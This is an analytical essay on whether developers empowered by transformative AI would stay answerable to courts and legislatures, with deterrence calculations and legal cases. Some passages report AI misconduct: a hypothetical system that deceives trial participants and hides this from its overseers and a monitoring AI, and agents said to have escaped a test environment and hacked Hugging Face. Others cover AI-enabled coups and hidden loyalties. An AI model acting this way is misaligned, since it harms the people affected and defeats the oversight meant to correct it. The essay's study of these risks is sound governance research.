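# Whether actors empowered by transformative AI would remain answerable to later review

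## The argument that success puts an AI decision beyond later review

Societies often control powerful people by judging their actions afterwards. A parliament or a court, for example, decides whether a minister or a company director acted acceptably and what the penalty should be if not. The same arrangement could apply to the people who build transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the economy and the balance of power as much as the industrial revolution did. The argument is that later review would fail in the cases where their decisions succeeded, because success would leave them stronger than whoever was meant to judge them.

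Suppose a laboratory has a new AI system ready to deploy, and its own staff put the chance of a catastrophe at 10%. Nobody outside the laboratory has approved the deployment, but a rival is close behind, so the directors go ahead. They publicly promise to open their records afterwards, answer questions and accept whatever judgment follows. No catastrophe occurs. Two years later, the system runs a large part of the country's economy and the laboratory is the richest company in history. A parliamentary committee then asks the directors to appear before it at a time of their choosing.

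The directors exposed everyone to a one-in-ten chance of disaster. If it was wrong to run that risk without permission, the good outcome does not make it right, so the committee still has a question to settle. But it must now question people on whom its members' voters and budgets depend. It is unclear whether the directors would face any penalty if the committee found against them. If they expected none from the start, the promise of later review may not have restrained them.

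### Having to explain and having to pay

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens's 2007 paper on the European Union, defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a legislature, a regulator, a board or an electorate. A later review is any such process that takes place after the decision.

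Scholars disagreed about whether consequences belong in the definition of accountability. Some thought it enough that an actor reports, justifies and debates. Bovens sided with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, since otherwise the actor offers only a "non-committal provision of information". He reads "consequences" broadly, to include bad publicity and the loss of a career. The argument about AI mostly concerns more severe ones, and "sanction" here means a consequence that the forum imposes, such as damages, a fine, prison or loss of office.

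A promise to answer for a decision can therefore be a promise to give reasons, which the *Introduction* to a Cambridge University Press book on the subject calls answerability, or a promise to remain subject to penalties. People who make the promise do not always say which they mean. Sam Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, writes as chief executive of OpenAI that "we deserve an enormous amount of scrutiny". He promises to be transparent about changes to the company's principles and to correct its course, but names no forum or sanction. A statement of principles would not usually list penalties, and OpenAI is liable in court like any other company, but his offer adds nothing to the courts' existing powers.

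Bovens also distinguishes vertical accountability, where the forum has formal power over the actor, from horizontal accountability, where the actor gives its account more or less voluntarily. The worry about AI is that a laboratory's accountability to parliament could be vertical on the day of deployment but become horizontal in practice after a great success. The law may still give parliament power over the laboratory, but the directors would attend only if they chose to.

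The prospect of later review can also influence decisions before they are made. Bovens notes that many actors anticipate a forum's bad verdict and adjust their policies to avoid it. This may be the most important effect of review for AI, because the deployment could be an irreversible decision, one whose main effects no later reviewer can undo. A verdict could still punish the directors or compensate those harmed, but most of the protection would have to come from what the directors expect when they decide.

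An advance control is a requirement that decision-makers must meet before they act, such as a licence, an approval or posted collateral, so it does not depend on what they expect from a later trial. Bovens treats such orders and regulations as control in a wider sense, not as accountability in themselves, because they do not have to involve anyone explaining their conduct to a forum.

### Three outcomes

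What can a later review do? That depends on how the decision turns out.

A recoverable failure does harm but leaves courts and governments working. Suppose the laboratory's system shuts down power grids for a week and people die. The victims can sue, prosecutors can demand documents, and the laboratory is probably weaker than before, so later review works about as well as it usually does.

A terminal failure is a catastrophe that leaves no forum to judge anyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the cognitive work humans do. Tan accepts that nobody could enforce liability after a terminal failure, but thinks liability would still deter one. Limited disasters and terminal failures have the same underlying cause, a system whose goals do not match human ones, and a developer cannot tell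 beforehand which would result. A developer that fears having to pay for a limited disaster therefore has a reason to guard against both. This is a fair reply to the view that the threat of punishment is useless against extinction.

The threat of punishment for failure is less useful against decisions that achieved what their makers wanted but imposed grave risk on others or lacked authority. It gives a laboratory a reason to avoid failure, but no comparable reason to ask permission. The more confident the laboratory's directors are, the less the threat restrains them, even though they may be wrong.

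### The argument step by step

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Success with transformative AI brings its makers great economic or political power.
2. That power lets them capture, delay or rewrite the review.
3. They foresee this when they decide.
4. So the threat of sanction weighs only on the outcomes in which they fail.

Steps 1 to 3 are empirical claims, though about events that have not happened yet. Step 4 is an inference from them.

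Some writers treat the first two steps as one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) holds that any group in control of a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, would be "insulated from political checks and balances". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) stays closer to step 1, forecasting that companies or countries at the frontier could turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance. It is better to keep the steps separate, because very rich companies lose lawsuits, so wealth alone does not show that its owner can escape judgment.

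Step 2 lists three ways of escaping later review. Capture is gaining enough influence over a forum that it no longer judges independently. Delay is postponing judgment until it can no longer do the decision-maker much harm. Rewriting is changing the law under which a forum will judge the decision. These methods require different amounts of power. A company can delay a judgment with good lawyers, but it needs a legislature to change a statute. The winner needs only one method to work, but it has to work against every forum that can impose a serious sanction. Capturing a regulator at home does little to protect a company if a foreign court can still seize its assets.

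Review depends throughout on the reviewer's strength relative to the actor under review. Bovens asks whether an arrangement meant to prevent abuse of power has forums powerful enough and sanctions strong enough to have a preventive effect. A regulator could pass that test when a laboratory deploys its system and fail it two years later, with the same staff and statute, only because the laboratory has grown.

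Step 3 is about belief because deterrence depends on what directors expect. Directors who wrongly think that success will put them beyond punishment are not deterred, even if a court later sends them to prison. The threat of punishment may still deter directors who never think about success, even if it could not have been carried out once they succeeded.

Step 4 broadly follows, but it is a claim about whether the winning directors are under threat of a penalty. People who could refuse a penalty are not under threat of it, even if they fully intend to accept it. The directors might still keep their word, appear before the committee and accept the penalty, but only their character would hold them to it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes a similar point about democracy as a whole, which after a successful American superintelligence project would rely on "the goodwill and competence of the few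 actors" in control.

The word "only" also makes step 4 the strongest version of the conclusion. If the directors think success might let them escape review but are far from sure, they still face some threat if they succeed, though less than the law intends. How much that threat deters them has to be calculated. Step 4 could also be true even if steps 1 and 2 were false. A perfectly independent court might let a reckless decision pass because it turned out well, and protecting the court from pressure would not prevent that.

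### The gamble that paid off and the seizure of power

Dangerous success can mean either a gamble that pays off or a seizure of power. In the gamble, the makers risk other people's lives, the disaster does not happen, and the result may be good for nearly everyone. The invented laboratory is an example. In a seizure of power, the success itself is the harm. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, gave 80,000 Hours the example of a head of state who has the government's and the military's AI systems trained to be loyal to him or her personally, and who can later cancel an election because those systems will break the law on command.

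The argument's premises need much less support when applied to a seizure of power than to a gamble. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, describe the extreme case as AI letting a few people severely disempower the majority, in an order that "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". Anyone who achieves that has escaped later review by definition, but whether anyone could achieve it remains open. The definition has three components: a small group acquires power, uses it to disempower most people, and entrenches the result. The laboratory that gambled and won has met only the first, and the claim that it could defeat a court needs evidence.

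Reviewers also face different obstacles in the two cases. After a seizure of power there are plenty of victims, but the judges may be afraid or may have been removed from office. The courts still function after a lucky gamble, but it is hard to say who should bring the case or what damages they could claim for a catastrophe that did not happen. A fine for breaking a licensing rule would avoid that problem, but only if the rule existed before the gamble.

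A gamble made in good faith can gradually become a seizure of power. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that those who control advanced AI could come to seize government power "either unintentionally or intentionally". Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she expects slower routes to power, through wealth and control of what people know, to matter alongside open power grabs. In one of her scenarios, elections continue, but political parties use AI systems run by large technology companies to help choose candidates, and the systems favour candidates who approve of those companies. A laboratory could gamble in good faith, win, and gradually gain similar influence. A reviewer could then infer little about what the laboratory had become from its directors' good intentions on the day of deployment.

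### What OpenAI's founders wrote in 2017

People inside the industry had this worry early. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and that November Altman wrote to Elon Musk that its bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity". By the summer of 2017 the founders had decided they needed billions of dollars for computing power, and they were negotiating over a for-profit company. OpenAI (2024) published the emails in a post while defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk.

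Musk offered, in effect, to take control first and answer to a board later. He proposed a board on which he would "unequivocally have initial control", but wrote that this would "change quickly" as the board grew to twelve or sixteen people and his influence fell to about a quarter. If everyone else on it was truly against him and his co-founders, he wrote, "we should probably lose".

On 20 September 2017 two of the other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, replied in an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said that he did not want such control, but they feared that he would keep it anyway as the company made real progress, "despite current intent to the contrary". He could have meant what he said in 2017 and still changed his mind once there was an AGI to control. They wrote that OpenAI's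 goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Musk feared one under Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival laboratory DeepMind, so they argued that it made no sense to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to".

They also considered resignation, the one sanction they held themselves. Musk had argued that their ability to leave was their greatest power, but they disagreed because the company would be "much more important than any individual" once it was on track to AGI. Their resignation could have wrecked the project in 2017, but it would do less and less damage as the project came closer to success. This is step 2 on a small scale, with colleagues as the forum and resignation as the sanction.

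The email contains evidence both for and against step 3. The two people who wrote it were at the centre of the project, yet they admitted that "because it seemed so hubristic, we have not been seriously considering the implications of ..." They had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. Once they considered what success would mean, they saw the problem clearly and wanted to solve it in advance through a different structure.

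The email has limits as evidence. It was part of a negotiation over control of a company, and OpenAI published it to show Musk in a bad light. There is little doubt about the wording, since *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman*, a separate compilation, has the same passage about dictatorship. But the email concerns a board's control over one man, which is quite different from the public's control over a company, and nobody tested its prediction. Musk replied nine minutes later that "Discussions are over", and he resigned as co-chair the following February.

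The quarrel eventually reached a court, where Musk claimed that OpenAI had betrayed its non-profit mission. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury in Oakland took two hours to find that he had sued after the three-year limit, and it did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The judge dismissed the case and Musk vowed to appeal (PBS, *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Although the court heard the conduct explained at length and did not judge it, the case does not support the argument. On the jury's finding, Musk lost because he sued too late, which does not show that OpenAI overpowered a court.

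Leading figures in the industry still voice this worry. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warned in January 2026 that after authoritarian governments "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Dean Ball of OpenAI, giving his own view in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), writes that concentrated power is the most serious category of AI risk in the long run. He borrows James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for written limits, which he does not expect to be enough on their own.

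## How much later punishment deters when only failures are punished

The standard way to calculate how much a threat of punishment deters comes from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), in which a potential offender compares the gain from an offence with the penalty, weighted by the chance of conviction. A risk-neutral person treats a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine like a certain loss of $100, and commits the offence if the gain is greater than that.

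Becker's model has a single chance of conviction, which does not depend on how well the offence turned out. For a decision about transformative AI it might depend mostly on that, so the calculation needs a separate term for each outcome. The expected sanction is the sum, over success, recoverable failure and terminal failure, of

probability of the outcome × chance of enforcement after it × size of the sanction.

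The term for terminal failure is always zero, since no forum survives it.

### A gamble with a 70% chance of success

Suppose the laboratory's directors put the chance of success at 70%, of recoverable failure at 20% and of terminal failure at 10%. They value success at 100, in units that combine money, power and fame, and value staying out and both kinds of failure at 0. The gamble therefore has an expected value of 70. Where enforcement is possible, it succeeds 80% of the time.

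If the courts can punish only recoverable failures, the expected sanction is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 times the penalty, so the penalty has to exceed about 438 to outweigh the 70. If the courts can review successes too, the directors could be punished in 90% of cases instead of 20%. The expected sanction rises to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 times the penalty, and a penalty of about 97 is enough.

The claim that later review "deters only failures" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean that only people who fail are punished, which is what step 4 of the argument holds. It could also mean that the threat of punishment discourages only decisions that would have failed, which is false because the directors do not know the outcome when they decide. A large enough penalty for failure will stop them from deploying the system at all. With a penalty of 450, they would not deploy it, even though it would probably have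 succeeded, and they would also avoid the 10% chance of terminal failure. The threat can deter a seizure of power in the same way, since people planning a coup do not know whether it will work either.

### The effect of confidence

Now suppose the directors put the chances at 95% for success, 4% for recoverable failure and 1% for unrecoverable failure. The gamble is worth 95 to them. If the courts can punish only recoverable failures, the multiplier falls to 0.04 × 0.8 = 0.032, and the penalty has to exceed about 2,970, nearly thirty times what success is worth. If the courts can review successes too, a penalty of about 120 is enough.

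When only failures are punished, the penalty needed to deter the directors depends on the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of recoverable failure. That ratio is 3.5 in the first case and almost 24 in the second, and it has no upper limit. If successes are punished too, the penalty needed never exceeds 100 ÷ 0.8 = 125, however confident the directors become.

Weaker deterrence is partly justified when the chance of terminal failure drops from 10% to 1%, because the gamble is safer. But 1% is still a very large risk, and a private company would be taking it on everyone's behalf.

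In one version of the example, enforcement after a success is impossible, and in the other it is as likely as after a failure. The directors may well expect something in between. The table gives the penalty needed to deter them if the chance of enforcement after a recoverable failure stays at 80%.

| Chance of enforcement after a success | Penalty needed if success is 70% likely | Penalty needed if success is 95% likely |
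|---|---|---|
| 0% | 438 | 2,970 |
| 10% | 304 | 748 |
| 40% | 159 | 231 |
| 80% | 97 | 120 |

The second row matters most for the argument because it shows that a forum can deter directors without being sure of overpowering the winner. If confident directors think there is even a one-in-ten chance that a court could still punish them after they succeed, the penalty needed to deter them falls by three quarters. The forum does need some chance of overpowering the winner, and the directors have to believe it has one.

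These figures hold only if the chances of enforcement are fixed and the directors are neutral about risk. A rich laboratory could spend money to reduce those chances, as the section on capture explains. Becker showed that for people who enjoy risk, the chance of punishment matters more than its severity. Founders of AI companies may enjoy risk, in which case a huge penalty with a 3% chance of enforcement would deter them less than these figures suggest.

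### What the directors believe and what they could lose

Suppose the true odds are 70%, 20% and 10%, but the directors believe the more optimistic set. A legislature that knows the true odds sets a penalty of 500 for recoverable failures and expects it to work. The directors deploy anyway, because they calculate an expected penalty of 500 × 0.032 = 16 against an expected gain of 95. If the courts could review successes too, a penalty of 125 would stop the directors whichever set of odds they believed. Reviewing successes therefore helps deter even people who are honestly mistaken about the odds.

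The laboratory that moves first is especially likely to be overconfident. If several laboratories could deploy a dangerous system and each estimates the risk for itself, the one with the lowest estimate will tend to go first. That laboratory may go ahead despite a penalty that would deter a typical one.

The example also left out the directors' own stake. In a terminal failure they would presumably lose everything, including their lives. If they count that as a loss of 100, equal to the gain from success, the penalty needed in the first case falls from 438 to 375. If they count it as a loss of 700 or more, no threat from a court is needed to deter them. In the second case the loss would have to be at least 9,500 to have the same effect, because self-preservation, like punishment, deters the directors less when they are more confident.

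A race weakens deterrence further. Directors who think a rival is about to deploy an equally dangerous system will see terminal failure as about equally likely whether or not they hold back, so that risk no longer deters them. They may also lose by staying out. If watching the rival win would be as bad as losing 20, the penalty needed in the first case rises from 438 to about 563.

Heavy penalties for failure can also give people who have already started a project a strong reason to hide problems or keep going. Some rulers similarly hold on to power because they fear a trial.

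### Penalties too large to pay

A court may be unable to impose a penalty of 438, let alone 2,970. The legal economist Steven Shavell described this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Someone who owns $1 million and might cause $10 million of harm will act as if the harm were only $1 million, because a court cannot take more than that. Such a person takes too little care, engages in the risky activity too often and has too little reason to buy insurance.

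Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, cannot give an AI developer a financial reason to avoid harms that would cost more than the company is worth. They add that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" liability unfair.

If the laboratory in the example has assets worth 50, the threat of losing all of them after a recoverable failure is an expected loss of only 8 for the directors, against an expected gain of 70. The failure itself would probably reduce those assets. After a success, the laboratory would have plenty of money to take, but a court might no longer be able to take it. The wealth that is supposed to protect a winner also makes much larger damages possible, which counts a little against the argument. Bonifacic (2026),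 in *Anthropic is now a public company worth more than $1 trillion*, reports that the company's value briefly passed $2 trillion in November. A company of that size could survive a judgment that would have bankrupted it a few years earlier.

Prison deters even people who have no money, but there is a limit to what one person can lose. A director might well consider a long sentence four times as bad as success would be good, which is roughly what the first case requires. It is much harder to believe that anyone would consider it thirty times as bad, especially if success means running the richest company in history.

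### Weil's proposal to punish near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) accepts that a court could not enforce damages after a catastrophe that bankrupted the developer or stopped the legal system from functioning. He therefore proposes charging developers for that risk earlier. When a system does limited harm in a way that suggests the harm could easily have been much worse, the court would award punitive damages on top of compensation for the victims' losses.

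Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its human overseers and from another AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in all. A jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, which is divided among the participants as punitive damages, so each receives $20 million on top of $100,000 in compensation.

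Weil wants to make developers pay for the risks they create, so that they proceed when the benefits are greater, whereas the worked examples aim to stop every gamble. His proposal would require a change in the law. Courts usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they are reluctant to award a high multiple of the compensation, which in this case would be 200 times. Weil argues that state courts have the power to change these rules, but he would prefer legislation, because developers need to know about the liability when they decide whether to proceed.

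The $2 billion covers the whole risk only if every such deployment leads to a lawsuit. If only one in four did, a developer would expect to pay $500 million for creating a risk of $2 billion. By Becker's reasoning, a court could correct for this by awarding $8 billion. The court would then have to estimate both how likely a catastrophe was and how often near misses come to light. Fewer developers could pay the larger award.

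The remedy would reach some deployments that were dangerous but succeeded. A system that runs much of an economy will probably injure somebody, and that person's lawyers could use the trial to show how reckless the original deployment was. The developer would have the money to pay, but the remedy would work only if the court could still rule against the developer.

A court could not award punitive damages for a success that injured nobody, since there would be no compensation for them to accompany. The jury would also lack the advantage Weil thinks it has over a regulator, that of having seen how the system failed. Weil acknowledges that his approach "doesn't work well if warning shots" are unlikely, though he sees no strong reason to think they are. A year later, *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025) still described liability as scaling with risk "as revealed in cases where individual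 plaintiffs suffer real injuries".

There is some reason to be less optimistic than Weil. He notes that the system in his example could have done more damage if it had concealed its faults until it had a better opportunity. Such a system would produce few near misses, so liability would be lowest for the most dangerous systems. He also concedes that the cheapest ways to prevent small harms might do less to prevent large ones. A developer who adopted them would reduce lawsuits more than it reduced the risk of catastrophe.

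Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with coverage that increases with the dangerous capabilities of their systems. This helps with two of the problems above, because the insurer has money when the developer does not and is likely to be more cautious than an enthusiastic founder. The developer also pays the premium at deployment, before anyone knows the outcome, just as it would post collateral. But insurers base premiums on the claims they expect to pay. If no court would order a payment after a clean success or a terminal failure, the premium will not reflect the danger in either case.

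### California's suit against OpenAI

A recent case fits the first half of the claim, that failures attract punishment. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and California later sued OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it.

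The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November, less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack. He is seeking civil penalties and a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the ones he considers risky. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. As of early December, no court had tested the allegations. The case is evidence that a visible failure leads quickly to a legal claim, even against one of the most powerful AI companies, but not yet that the claim leads to a sanction.

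The failure's visibility seems to have mattered a great deal. The California Attorney General says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and accuses it of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. OpenAI says it has cooperated with his office. Other states have also asked for more information, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The attack on Hugging Face had an outside victim who noticed it. If a failure has no such victim and the company keeps it quiet, the directors are no more likely to be punished for it than for a success, and the 20% chance of recoverable failure in the worked example overstates how often they would have to answer for one.

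The legal theory in the suit could reach further than Weil's. Bonta argues that OpenAI is a "public nuisance" because its conduct puts infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. If the courts accept this argument, a state might be able to act against a dangerous practice without waiting for a badly injured plaintiff, although it took a break-in to prompt this suit.

To deter the gamble in the first worked example, a court would have to impose a penalty as well as take the profits. If it took the entire gain 80% of the time when the gamble succeeded, the directors would still keep 14 on average, and they would lose nothing if the gamble failed.

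### Anthropic's copyright settlement

Anthropic's payment to authors is evidence against the claim that successful companies escape punishment. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued Anthropic in 2024 for using pirated books to train its chatbot, Claude. The following summer, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of them from pirate websites. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. A plaintiffs' lawyer called it the largest known copyright recovery in history, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

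Alsup gave preliminary approval in September 2025, and another judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. In November, the first payments were expected to go out in the week of the 23rd, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website. They were to cover about 70% of each award, with the rest to follow once Anthropic made its final payment into the fund. An appeal remains, but Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* describes it as a dispute over which law firms share in the fees.

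Anthropic (2025) announced on 2 September, the same month the settlement received preliminary approval, that it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. The settlement was about 0.8% of that valuation, or 12% of the money raised. It is 0.15% of the $1 trillion that Bonifacic reported fourteen months later.

Whether a sum like that would deter anyone depends on what it is compared with. It is many times the retail price of the books, but if having them early added even 1% to Anthropic's value in 2025, the company gained more than it paid. The sum should be compared with the time and money Anthropic saved by not obtaining the books lawfully, which outsiders cannot easily estimate.

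The case shows that a rich and fast-growing AI company can lose on an important point in court and pay a very large sum. But Anthropic had nowhere near the power that step 1 of the argument describes, so the case is better evidence about wealthy companies than about dominant ones. The authors also had advantages that people exposed to a disaster that never happened would lack. They could list the books Anthropic had copied, and US copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, without proof of what the owner lost. For 482,000 books, the maximum comes to about $72 billion, roughly 40% of what Anthropic was then worth, which probably helps explain why it settled. No comparable law sets damages for exposing the public to a catastrophe that does not happen.

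## What power success with AI could bring, and who could still overrule it

Anthropic was worth $183 billion when it settled with the authors, and it still had to pay. Success with AI would put its makers beyond review only if it brought them far more wealth than that, or another kind of power. The laboratory in the example could make itself indispensable to the state, acquire the means to use force, or control what people know. How much wealth or other power it would need depends on whether it faces a court, a legislature or a foreign government.

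### Four kinds of power

Wealth is the easiest kind of power to measure. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no company earns as much as 1% of world output, and no country earns more than a quarter. However rich a company becomes, a court can enforce a judgment against it by ordering its bank to hand over the money, as long as judges are honest and banks and police obey them.

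A legislature is more vulnerable to wealth because it depends on tax revenue. Suppose the laboratory made $3 trillion in profit a year, about a tenth of American output. At the current 21% rate, it would owe about $630 billion in federal corporate tax, more than a tenth of all federal revenue. Lawmakers would be reluctant to do anything that might reduce that sum, although some would want to raise the rate. A foreign government can take only what the company keeps or earns within its borders. The company could ignore that government by giving up the market, which large companies can already afford to do in small countries.

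A company is indispensable when the state cannot replace its product soon enough. A judge would hesitate to order the shutdown of a system that hospitals or air defences relied on. But the judge could still fine the company or imprison its directors, since the system would keep running without them, and a legislature could nationalise the company. The directors could escape punishment and nationalisation only if they were indispensable themselves, for instance because only they could control the system. A company could resist a foreign government more easily. If the country relies on computers and engineers abroad, its government cannot take them over, and the company could threaten to cut off the service.

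Coercive power is the ability to use force or resist it. A court's orders bind a defendant only if the police will enforce them, and much the same is true of a legislature's laws. A head of government whom the police and the army obey may therefore already have enough force to ignore both institutions. A company has almost no coercive power, so to ignore them it would have to defeat the police and then the army, or supply the systems on which both run. A foreign government cannot ordinarily arrest someone who stays in their own country, so a winner needs only enough force to deter it from attacking.

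A laboratory's directors could mislead a court with little control over information, because a court can judge only on the evidence it has. If nobody outside the laboratory understands the system, the directors might win a case by concealing a single set of test results, provided that no employee talks. Misleading a legislature is harder, since its members have other sources and opponents eager to contradict them. The laboratory would need enough influence over news and online discussion to swing close elections. A foreign government with its own press and intelligence service would be the hardest to mislead. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, argues that AI is already as persuasive as some people and could soon surpass all of them, which would reduce the control needed in each case.

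### How a small lead could become dominance

Most of these thresholds are far above anything a company has reached. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains how one might reach them quickly. She first argues that people increasingly need AI to protect them from AI, because only AI can find and fix software flaws as fast as other AI systems find them. At present several companies could supply that protection, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other in AI development for the last couple of years.

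If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months would correspond to a much larger difference in capability. Suppose some measure of capability doubles every six months. A company three months ahead has a system about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If the doubling time falls to two weeks, the same three months contain six and a half doublings, and the leader's system is about 90 times as capable. These numbers are invented, but they show why a race can look close until shortly before one company pulls away.

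Cotra thinks there is a good chance that the company in front when AI matches human researchers will soon have systems vastly more powerful than anyone else's. Police and soldiers might then have to "rely entirely on *Claude*" for protection from Claude, which would make one company indispensable to the state. If that company had trained its systems to obey its chief executive, the executive would have power over the police and the army. The company might also gain coercive power without the government's help, by keeping its best systems to itself and using them to design weapons that threatened the US military.

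The argument's weak point is how long the lead lasts. A rival three months behind will reach the leader's present level in three months, however wide the gap looks. The leader has to turn its advantage into something permanent within that time, or hold its rivals back. The gap would also narrow if rivals could use the leader's best models in their own research. One of Cotra's two proposed rules would require companies to sell access to every model they use internally.

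Cotra's condition may already be partly met. *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that since roughly the summer AI "has been advancing drastically faster", mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Amodei describes this as happening across the industry. That is somewhat reassuring, since no single company has the acceleration to itself, but it doesn't resolve Cotra's concern. If every company moves faster along the same path and they remain a few months apart, the capability gap between them still grows.

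Heads of government already command force, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. AI would remove that dependence if it could replace these people and outperform the best human experts at strategy and weapons development. They warn that leaders could have an AI workforce loyal to them alone, as in Hadshar's example, that people in charge of an AI project could give its systems a hidden loyalty, or that a few insiders could keep the most capable systems for their own use.

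Later review by courts also depends on other people's cooperation. A ruling against a president takes effect because officials follow it. If the president had replaced those officials with AI systems that obeyed only the president, he or she could ignore the ruling. A general strike would not help much either, since it pressures a ruler only if the ruler needs the strikers.

The argument requires states both to hand much of their administration and armed forces to AI and to fail to control whom the AI obeys. Davidson and colleagues expect armed forces to be cautious, but think competition could rush them into using systems without adequate safeguards. A country that automated its army and made the systems refuse illegal orders might be better protected against a coup than it is now.

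Forums could also lose power without anyone seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and states have served human interests because they could not thrive without human participation. Once machines are cheaper and better, organisations that keep people in their jobs lose out to those that replace them. A state that raised most of its revenue from AI profits would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Companies could spend their growing profits on influencing policy and public opinion, which would let them replace more people and become even richer.

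This drift would weaken voters and legislatures, but it would not necessarily strengthen the people who made the original decision. The lost power might be spread among many companies, or pass to AI systems that nobody controls. A laboratory's directors might have little to fear from a weakened legislature and still lose their power to a competitor. Kulveit and colleagues therefore give a reason to expect weak reviewers, but steps 1 and 2 need more than that.

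### Competitors and governments

The most obvious objection to step 1 is that the race is close. Cotra herself calls ChatGPT and Claude fairly interchangeable. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, are only some months behind. A government that falls out with one developer can switch to another or run an open-weight model itself, with some loss of quality. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) includes the possibility that "not much" happens after a company or country builds AGI, because bottlenecks slow further progress, competitors soon catch up and governments adapt.

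Today's competition is good evidence that no AI developer is dominant now, but much weaker evidence about a developer that has just automated its own research. How well others could check such a developer depends on the speed of progress. If a model from six months ago is only a little worse than the newest one, police and regulators who have the older model can still investigate a company that has the newer one. If six months of progress comes to mean a 90-fold difference or more, the older model may be useless to them.

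A government also has powers that do not depend on the quality of its AI. It can cut off a data centre's electricity, arrest a company's directors or take over the company. It has to act before the company has weapons or has made the police dependent on it, so it needs to know what the company's best systems can do. Linch, in a comment on Cotra's article, thought partial or full nationalisation of AI companies was much more likely than a company overpowering the state, and worried about nationalisation too.

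nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, puts numbers on these possibilities. The post, which also appeared in Forethought's newsletter, gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. Heads of government feature in most of these scenarios. In the two likeliest, an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI, or the head of a democratic government joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes led by the head of a company come to only about 8%, mainly because a company must get past its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

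Both figures assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who sees a 50% chance that both assumptions hold would halve the figures to get the overall probability of such an outcome. The figures come from gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and nonplus gives wide ranges for them. They are useful mainly for ranking the routes, and the ranking rests on an argument that readers can check.

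A successful company's chance of escaping later review could be a good deal higher than the 8%, because avoiding a sanction is much easier than controlling the future. A company could be far too weak to overpower a government but useful enough for the government to leave it alone. The limit of 25 people also excludes a company in which a few hundred directors, investors and senior staff share power, although they could be just as hard to punish.

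### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the U.S. Defense Department tested what a government can do to a leading AI developer. The facts come mostly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to integrate AI across the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

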